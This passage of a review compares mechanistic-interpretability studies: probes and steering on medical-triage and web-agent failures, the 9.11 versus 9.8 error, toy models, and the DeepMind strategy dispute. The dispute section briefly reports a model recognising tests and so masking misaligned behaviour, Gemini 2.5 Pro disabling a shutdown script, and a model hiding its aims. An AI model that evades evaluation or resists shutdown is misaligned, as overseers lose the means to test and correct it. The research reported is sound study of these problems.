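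In the best result for Qwen, the number of flagged hazards rose from 65 to 80, leaving three quarters of the missed ones uncorrected. At strength 5, the direction clearly did better than a random one, but the group ran out of computing time before making this comparison at strength 10. The comparison also covers only hazards, so a direction that made Qwen recommend urgent care more often for everyone would look good in this table even if it caused many false alarms.

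### A smaller gap than it seemed

The 53-point figure overstates the gap, partly because it subtracts the share of hazards flagged from an AUROC, which measures something else. The scoring was also too strict. It searched Qwen's answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Better scoring showed that Qwen had flagged 73 per cent of the hazards, which reduced the gap to 25 points.

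About half of the 79 apparent misses were therefore hazards that Qwen had flagged in other words, so no intervention could have repaired them. The steering directions may also partly reflect how Qwen phrases its advice, since the group computed them by comparing "flagged" with "missed" cases.

The probe's score is also hard to interpret. It was already 96 per cent at the lowest layer, where the model has done little processing, so the words in the message may have been enough to produce it. Most hazards came from the doctor's messages and most harmless cases from real patients, so a classifier that recognised only the source of a message would reach an AUROC of about 83 per cent. Testing the probe on the doctor's messages alone would show how much its score depends on the source.

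Basu and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that it does. This is sensible advice even if the gap is smaller than they report.

### Web agents that choose actions not on the page

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) used the same Qwen model as an agent on live websites. At each step, they gave it a task, a description of the page and a list of available actions, and told it to choose from the list. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, the agent tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have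 clicked on "Shop".

The group used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the activations of earlier layers, to see which word each layer favoured. Before invalid actions, the late layers favoured general words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The agent seems to settle on a plan that would work on many websites, whether or not the current page allows it.

A probe could predict an invalid action with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction as the agent started to name the page element turned 85 per cent of invalid actions into valid ones and made 7 per cent of valid actions invalid. If these rates held for all actions, the share of invalid ones would fall from 33 to about 9 per cent. However, a valid action is only one that appears on the list, and it may not help with the task. Doubling the steering strength corrected no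 invalid actions and made 97 per cent of the valid ones invalid.

When the group replaced the prompt's JSON list with an ordinary numbered list, steering corrected only 58 per cent of invalid actions. The direction the probe had learned therefore depended on the list's format as well as on the error.

Changing particular components achieved much less. The best combination of changes, tripling the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halving that of three MLPs, corrected 8.9 per cent of invalid actions but spoiled 2.4 per cent of valid ones. The group could also cause errors by amplifying a single MLP tenfold, but this does not show that the MLP was the source of the original errors, because the agent then produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000" instead of its usual plausible inventions.

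The group had more success locating the part of the input that mattered. Adding noise to the list of actions reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while adding it to the task description left the probability at 0.67. But restoring any single attention or MLP layer recovered at most 0.08 of the lost probability, and the group could not tell which property of the list caused the agent's mistake.

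### What makes long runs difficult

Activation patching needs closely matched prompts, but two steps of an agent usually differ in page, task and history. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by removing a valid choice from the list. The agent then produced an invalid action in only 38 per cent of cases. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28 per cent of the time, and the runs had often reached different pages, so the researchers could no longer compare them.

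In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element earlier in the run. Corrupting the list had little effect on those steps, because the agent could copy the name from its history instead. An average over all steps would hide the difference between those steps and the rest.

Sparse autoencoders did not help either. The group used one that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, and the features that best separated valid from invalid actions had no obvious connection to the error.

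The researchers conclude that they can predict an invalid action and often prevent it, but that existing tools do not show how the agent chooses its actions. They call for autoencoders trained on agents' runs, methods that track when an agent commits to a plan, and test cases where the cause of the failure is known. Their evidence supports this for long runs, but some of the difficulties are not specific to agents. For instance, a direction tied to the prompt format could also cause trouble when a model answers a single question.

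### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce examined why language models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Many of the neurons active on this question had descriptions that mentioned Bible verses or dates. This suggested that the model might be treating the numbers as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model compared numbers more accurately.

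The descriptions came from another language model, which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had used in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. On automated measures, those descriptions were similar in quality to a human expert's. But a good description of what activates a neuron does not establish how the neuron affects the answer.

The improvement shows that the suppressed neurons influenced the comparison, but it does not prove that the model confused decimals with verses or dates. Suppressing them might have made the model prefer the number with fewer digits, which is right for 9.8 and 9.11 but wrong for 9.3 and 9.41. Researchers can check this by including both kinds of pair, and can suppress equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions as a control. They can also activate the "verse" neurons on comparisons that the model gets right, which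 should produce the error if the model does confuse decimals with verses.

Other researchers have blamed the way models represent numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent each digit on its own circle, which could explain why a model fails to judge a number by its overall size. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and the model then compares 11 with the last digit of the other number.

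*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that suggest neither account can be complete. The model always gave the wrong answer in a question-and-answer format and always gave the right one when the same numbers appeared in a simpler format. It also compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats. If the order of verses or the size of the last token decided the answer, the model should have failed on that pair too.

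Sandoval repaired the error by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the simple format into the question-and-answer format. Copying in the opposite direction caused the error. This is better causal evidence than suppression alone, but it comes from very few cases. The 1,000 repetitions used the same question with randomness turned off, so they add little to a single run. Only two of the five number pairs tested produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair failed completely on one of them, 10.9 and 10.11.

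Sandoval also claims that only even-numbered heads can repair the error, and that any eight of them are enough. This is surprising because a head's number is mostly an arbitrary label, since reordering the heads within a group that shares keys and values would not change what the model computes. The cause of this well-known error remains open until someone repeats the result in other models and on more numbers.

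### A misleading feature in GPT-2

Failures might be easier to explain when researchers already know how a model succeeds. For example, earlier work had identified the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to work out that John gave a drink to Mary and not to himself, a task Schiffman also used. Some attention heads in the circuit suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that distinguish the model's failures on this task from its successes.

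The model got 239 of 300 prompts right. Of the autoencoder's 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between successes and failures. The feature with the largest difference was on average 56 times as active in the failures, and its automatically generated description mentioned cryptographic keys. The feature responded to prompts in which someone gave away "the keys". There were 45 such prompts, and the model failed on 42 of them, but on only 19 of the other 255.

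When the researchers removed the feature, the number of right answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. This result did not support the obvious explanation, that the model had confused door keys with encryption keys and so failed to track the names. When they repeated the analysis with four other random selections of prompts, "the keys" caused failure rates of at least 75 per cent each time, but a different feature ranked highest.

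The autoencoder did not help predict failures better either. A classifier using its 100 best features had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for one using the ordinary activations. The features did lead the researchers to a word that makes the task much harder, although sorting the errors by object would have revealed the same thing. They did not connect the failure to the known circuit.

The circuit may not have failed. "The keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", and the audit counted every answer except the right name as an error. Comparing the probabilities of the two names would show whether GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one, or just ranked a word like "the" above the right name.

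### Three explanations for a failed repair

A repair can fail because the model contains the right information but does not use it, because the part researchers located accompanies the error without causing it, or because the intervention was too crude. These explanations predict different results in further experiments.

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Information present but unused | Remove the information, then restore it and train only the later layers | Removal changes nothing, but training repairs the error |
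| Located part not the cause | Copy that part's activations from a closely matched run that succeeds | The error remains, but copying another part repairs it |
| Intervention too crude | Compare this copying with the original intervention | Copying repairs the error with less damage |

All of these experiments need a positive control, a similar intervention that is known to work. In Basu's experiment, intervening on autoencoder features changed no answers, and neither did intervening on random features. Later layers may have compensated for the change, as the group suggests, but a weak or faulty intervention would give the same result.

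There is good evidence that models can contain information they do not express. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Probes identified the larger number 94 to 99 per cent of the time, while the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent. Two of the models nearly always chose the second number, apparently imitating the example in the prompt.

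Further training on such questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent. When the training also aimed to make the probe more accurate, the average rose to 95 per cent, although one model did slightly worse. This fits the idea that the models had not been using the information, but training could also have taught them the comparison from scratch. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could freeze the layers up to the probe and train only the later ones, with and without the information that the probe reads. If training works much better with it, the later layers had not been using useful information.

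Steering can also work when an attempt to read the answer from the model fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used function vectors to make a Llama model name the capitals of countries with 88 per cent accuracy, yet the logit lens placed the right answer among its top ten words only 6 per cent of the time. Sometimes reading and steering both work, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), where a direction that indicates the language of a text could also switch the language of a model's output. By contrast, *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable signal in Gemma for whether earlier gains and losses were final, but steering with it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

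*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) came closest to separating the three explanations. The study examined medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from the model's other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7 per cent from always choosing the more common kind. None of the 29 versions of steering reliably improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions.

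The same steering code could change how often the model refused requests, so it worked in principle. It was also strong enough to change 38 to 56 per cent of the exam answers in the conditions that Liu examined in detail. Removing the direction associated with the errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average, so the model probably uses the information that the probe detects.

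A small network that learned to adjust each activation individually raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong. Fixed steering was probably too crude, but that can't fully explain its failure, because the more flexible method also made many right answers wrong. Liu suggests that the error signal shares its direction with computation the model needs, but acknowledges that the direction could instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning. Copying activations between closely matched right and wrong attempts would be a useful next step.

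Even without a repair, a probe can help decide which answers to trust. When Liu used one to withhold the least reliable 40 per cent of answers, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3 per cent. Taking the most common of ten answers to each question gave 72.7 per cent accuracy on all the questions without looking inside the model, but required ten times the computation.

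## What each route shows, misses and costs

The table compares the cases on six points. "Known beforehand" lists what the researchers could check their account against. Claude 3.5 Haiku has two rows because its invented facts were a failure from the start, while its line breaks were a skill.

| Case | Behaviour explained | Known beforehand | Why researchers chose it | New errors predicted | Found in other models | Repair |
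|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 95% of the variance in the logits | Right answers | Simple task | Numbers on opposite sides of a circle | Rotation, at other frequencies | Not needed |
| Second-largest number | Nearly all with 10 weights, 5 of 16 neurons with 432 | Right answers | Simple task | Error rate of the smallest network | Not tested | Better networks built by hand |
| Superposition | Which features the network stores, and how | The features themselves | Suspected mechanism | Attacks on small classifiers | Likely | None based on the mechanism |
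| Small language models | A few simple tasks, almost fully | Right answers | Simple tasks | Brackets in long lists | Induction heads, but with a smaller role | Not attempted |
| Repeated words | The start of the drift, not the text that follows | Right output | Striking failure | False sinks without repetition | Yes, with differences | One neuron, in published examples |
| Long addition | 80% of the variation in one model's error rate | Right answers | Errors on random sums | Cascading carries, in a small transformer | Similar errors in two more models | About 30% of wrong digits |
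| Haiku's invented facts | One switch | True answers | Known failure | None | Similar features in Gemma and Llama | One example |
| Haiku's line breaks | The main steps | Right line breaks | Reliable skill | Miscounting after "@@" | Similar features | Not needed |
| Triage, web agents and 9.11 | Little | Doctors' judgements, valid actions, right answers | Practical failures | Only with a probe | Mostly untested | From almost nothing to 85% |

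The percentages are not comparable because one measures the variance in a network's logits and another measures the variation in an error rate. The column for new errors is more informative. Two of the most convincing predictions were that a sparse model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones and that "@@" would make Haiku miscount a line. One of these models was small and the other large, but both times the researchers began with something the model did well, knew the right answer and could change the input in small steps. Studies that begin with a failure are at a disadvantage because their account has to fit a known error before it can predict a new one.

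When a mechanism recurs in other models, its general procedure carries over better than the parts that implement it. Trott (2025) tested this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* by comparing previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on, across Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, trained from different random starting weights. The heads developed very similarly in all the models, but their positions in the network were less consistent. In larger models they appeared earlier in training and became stronger. Someone who has studied one model can therefore expect such heads in another, but still has to find where they are.

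The routes also differ in how much compute and research time they need. Toy models take little compute to train, but several groups needed about three years to work out how one-layer networks add, and ARC has still not explained its network with 432 weights. Sparse language models are easier to read than ordinary ones but take far more compute to train and run. Even a partial explanation of a large model can take a long time. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Researchers worked intensively for months to find the components involved in a single task, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

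### Damaging a chip that engineers understand

Ablation and failure-driven analysis both infer how a system works from how it breaks. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this kind of reasoning on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Engineers understand this chip completely, so they could check the results against how it actually works.

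They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 others it stopped all three games. For the remaining few hundred, it stopped some games but not others. Since some were necessary for only one game, a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that it had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

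That conclusion would be wrong, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two bits, and none is specialised for a game. The chip would pass the neurologists' test of double dissociation. Damage to one transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and damage to another does the reverse, although the chip has no separate part for either game.

Observing the chip without damaging it was also misleading. How often some transistors switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five examples they presented were not directly related to that brightness. A probe used to read a quantity from a language model can mislead researchers in the same way. Another method reduced all the transistors' activity to six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing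 memory. These signals are real, but finding them did not explain how the chip processes information.

Interpretability researchers can avoid some of this experiment's limitations. Starting a video game involves many functions at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging the chip would be more informative if it repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who study how a model closes a quotation mark have narrowed the task in this way. They can also use activation patching. The chip study therefore counts most against explanations that rest on ablation alone, such as the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning. That claim became much weaker once Yin and Steinhardt controlled for the overlap with other heads.

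Jonas and Kording also recommend that neuroscientists test their methods on systems they already understand. This is a good argument for toy models, but most trained networks fit it imperfectly, because training produces the mechanism and nobody knows in advance what it will be. Researchers studying networks trained on modular addition knew the right answer to every sum but still disagreed about the algorithm the networks used. Networks with handmade weights, like those ARC built, are closer to the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, and so is the superposition model, whose features the researchers defined themselves.

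A successful repair is good evidence for an explanation only if the explanation predicted which repair would work. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik, whose 2002 essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio inspired the chip study, treated the ability to repair a broken system as the test of understanding it. The one-neuron correction for repeated words is impressive by that standard, but steering also corrected most of a web agent's invalid actions even though nobody knew why the agent had chosen them.

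### Striking failures and typical ones

Researchers tend to hear about a failure because people found it strange, so the failures they study are a biased sample. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, made this selection explicit. The group started from mistakes that had spread on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one model in a panel failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd, a criterion the group called "Shock Value". After checks with human volunteers, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of four close variants.

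Even on questions selected in this way, the five best of 18 models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time. They did worse on consistency, with an average chance of about 86 per cent of answering all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. This is partly because 58 per cent of the questions included an image, but the models were also less reliable on those questions. The large language model failures in the table all involve text or numbers, so they may reveal little about the simple mistakes that the best models still make most often.

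The failures were also concentrated in particular questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants together produced only 11 failures. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures in just one variant. In these cases the models could evidently do that kind of task, so an explanation such as "models cannot reason about space" would be too broad. This pattern could help failure-driven analysis because activation patching needs closely matched prompts, such as a failed question and its solved variants.

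Errors that a model makes only some of the time are harder to study. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. When the same prompt produces both right and wrong answers, random choices made as the model generates its answer may decide the outcome, and a single run shows little about the cause.

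How striking a failure seems also depends on what people are good at. Kelly's group compared people and models on 19 kinds of question and found that models tended to do better on the kinds people did worse on (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects, one of the easiest tasks for people. A mistake can therefore surprise people without being unusual for a model or especially informative about its mechanism.

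Random sampling reduces this bias. Bie's group used random sums, so it could report how common each kind of mistake was. Studies that look for mechanisms also have a selection problem. Researchers who train toy models choose tasks with a neat structure, which makes a neat mechanism more likely. Lindsey's group likewise published only cases where its graphs were informative.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

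An explanation should help researchers predict what a model will do on inputs unlike those they have studied. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers of one to three layers. Each had to decide whether a string of brackets was valid. The training examples were compatible with two rules. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols, the counting rule accepts a string of length $n$ when

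$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened:

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could classify them all correctly with either rule. The group tested the networks on strings like ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. Most networks clearly followed one rule or the other, and a few used a cruder shortcut based on the first symbol.

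The group used only a network's attention patterns on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. In some networks, certain attention heads treated positions where too many brackets had closed differently from other positions. Networks with these heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. One-layer networks had no such heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

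Ablation showed that only one type of these heads implements the nesting rule. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. In networks with heads that always attended more to violations, this made the networks follow the nesting rule less accurately. In networks with another type, which attended to violations only if the string also ended in one, the same change made them follow it more accurately. Heads of the second type were a reliable sign of the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. The group compares this to the link between red hair and a person's tolerance of painkillers, which can be useful for prediction without showing what causes what.

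The experiment also shows a weakness of ablation. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on new ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. Networks may have backup circuits that work on familiar inputs but fail on unusual ones.

This method needs many networks whose behaviour on new inputs is already known, so that researchers can learn which patterns go with which rule. Li's group confirmed the result with 79 small models that turned English statements into questions, but nobody can train hundreds of versions of a leading chatbot for such a comparison.

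In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which answers from a single large model, Llama 3 8B, would be right. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was within a given range, which requires working out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. Interventions had already shown where the model represents such intermediate results.

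The group's best method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies one of these results from a new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. Suppose the new prompt asks about a price above the lower limit, and a known prompt asks whether 3 dollars is between 5 and 10 dollars. If the model has computed "above the lower limit" properly for the new prompt, copying this result should change its answer to the known prompt from "no" to "yes". The group repeats the test with $k$ known prompts and calculates

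$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\,y_i = \hat y_i\,\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the answer after copying, $\hat y_i$ is the answer that the mechanism predicts, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A low score suggests that the model did not use its normal procedure on the new prompt, so its answer is probably wrong.

Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in ten ways, for example by adding typos or using a different language. Their method predicted right answers best in eight of the ten settings. When they changed the currency in the price task, the method separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86. The model's own confidence and an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt both scored 0.63.

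The method worked best on tasks with a clear procedure. On ordinary exam questions from many subjects, it did no better than the model's confidence, probably because the questions had little in common except their multiple-choice format. It also requires the mechanism to be known already and takes several extra runs for each answer.

The two studies predict different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether researchers need to know causes. Li's group predicted the general rule that a network follows, and could learn from many other networks which signs to trust. Huang's group predicted single answers from one model under changed conditions, where a sign that plays no part in the computation is more likely to stop working. Signs alone can still be somewhat useful in large models. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted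 from attention patterns whether a model's output would be correct, with 55 to 70 per cent accuracy. The method is meant mainly to help researchers decide, with little computation, which components to study in more detail.

### The dispute over strategy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its leader, Neel Nanda, was first author of the original study of modular addition. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers instead choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on a current model that tracks progress towards a longer-term goal.

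The team mainly argues that researchers can easily fool themselves without such a test. It had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of that year because nobody knew what a better reconstruction was good for. The team learned more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but simple probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

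The team's favourite example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers calculated a steering vector from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to make the model less likely to treat a test as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, but their result corrected a misleading safety test. The team acknowledges that such a vector could itself cause misaligned behaviour, but doubts that this one did.

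Some failures can be studied without access to a model's activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This analysis took very little effort and correctly predicted a fix, but it did not identify a mechanism inside the network.

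A commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries are hard to justify in advance, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do. It recommends pausing after about two weeks to look for evidence that a project is leading somewhere. That is a sensible time to check a small project, but it would have been too early for most of the work on modular addition.

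A few days after the announcement, Gao, the first author of the study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares simple experiments on a model to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model behaves well only because it is hiding its aims. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails, if researchers know why it works.

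Gao points to progress. In 2022, the first detailed circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. With sparse models, researchers can now explain similarly complex behaviour using about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because researchers trained the newer models to be readable. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding.

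A commenter replied that fully understanding a large model is impossible because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter added that if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than before, their goal is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one, but also wanted work on the ambitious approach to continue. The argument is a strong reply to the demand for completeness, but it does not affect Gao's point that deeper explanations may last longer.

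Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the search for mechanisms more broadly. They argue that researchers should study large patterns of activity instead of neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to read must leave out most of the detail, including unusual cases, where many dangers arise. They also list methods that produced exciting results and later disappointed. For instance, some maps meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on barely changed when other researchers randomised layers of the network.

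An explanation can be useful without covering a whole model, although the argument about unusual cases is serious. The account of Haiku's line breaks covers one narrow behaviour, but it still led researchers to an unusual case that nobody had noticed. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer an alternative that includes finding and changing directions in a model's activations, but its record is also mixed. Steering of this kind left most missed medical hazards uncorrected and did not reliably improve answers to medical exam questions.

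The critics have a stronger case when they doubt that results from toy models will carry over. Google DeepMind does not consider toy models, or even GPT-2 Small, among the most useful to study, because they differ so much from leading models that researchers may end up studying their quirks. It accepts that some projects on such models can be good, but wants a more convincing case for them. The team credits several people, including the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, with making many of its points earlier.

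Defenders of toy models can point to biology. Gregor Mendel discovered rules of heredity in peas, whose traits were easy to separate and count, and medical researchers test treatments on mice before they try them on people. But many drugs that work in mice fail in people, so researchers have to check the results at each step. Interpretability has a similar case in induction heads, which reappeared in large models but mattered less for few-shot learning there than work on small models had suggested.

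Jacob Hilton of ARC draws a different lesson from the dispute, arguing in January 2026 that supporters of full understanding had put too much effort into partly understanding extremely complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. In the abstract of an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on networks with fewer than 1,500 weights as "surprisingly difficult". This difficulty supports Hilton's view that researchers have skipped a necessary step, but it also suggests that full understanding of a chatbot is very far away. Hilton accepts that the small networks may mainly show how hard the problem is.

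The dispute only partly matches the choice between toy models and failures. Gurnee's group looked for a detailed mechanism in a commercial model, but started from a skill, not a failure. Gao's group trained small models to be readable, but studying one of their circuits revealed an error that ordinary models also make. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks include finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, a task that involves neither a toy network nor a natural failure. Hendrycks and Hiscott would be sceptical of a neuron-level explanation whether it came from a small network or the failure of a large one. ARC studies tiny networks, but it doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it eventually wants for large ones.

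Researchers can also combine the two routes, as Wen's group did when it used small transformers trained on addition to study the digit errors of large models. The results suggested that blurred carrying might be an unfinished stage of learning. Researchers could test this by training a large model further on addition and checking whether the clusters in its activations move apart.
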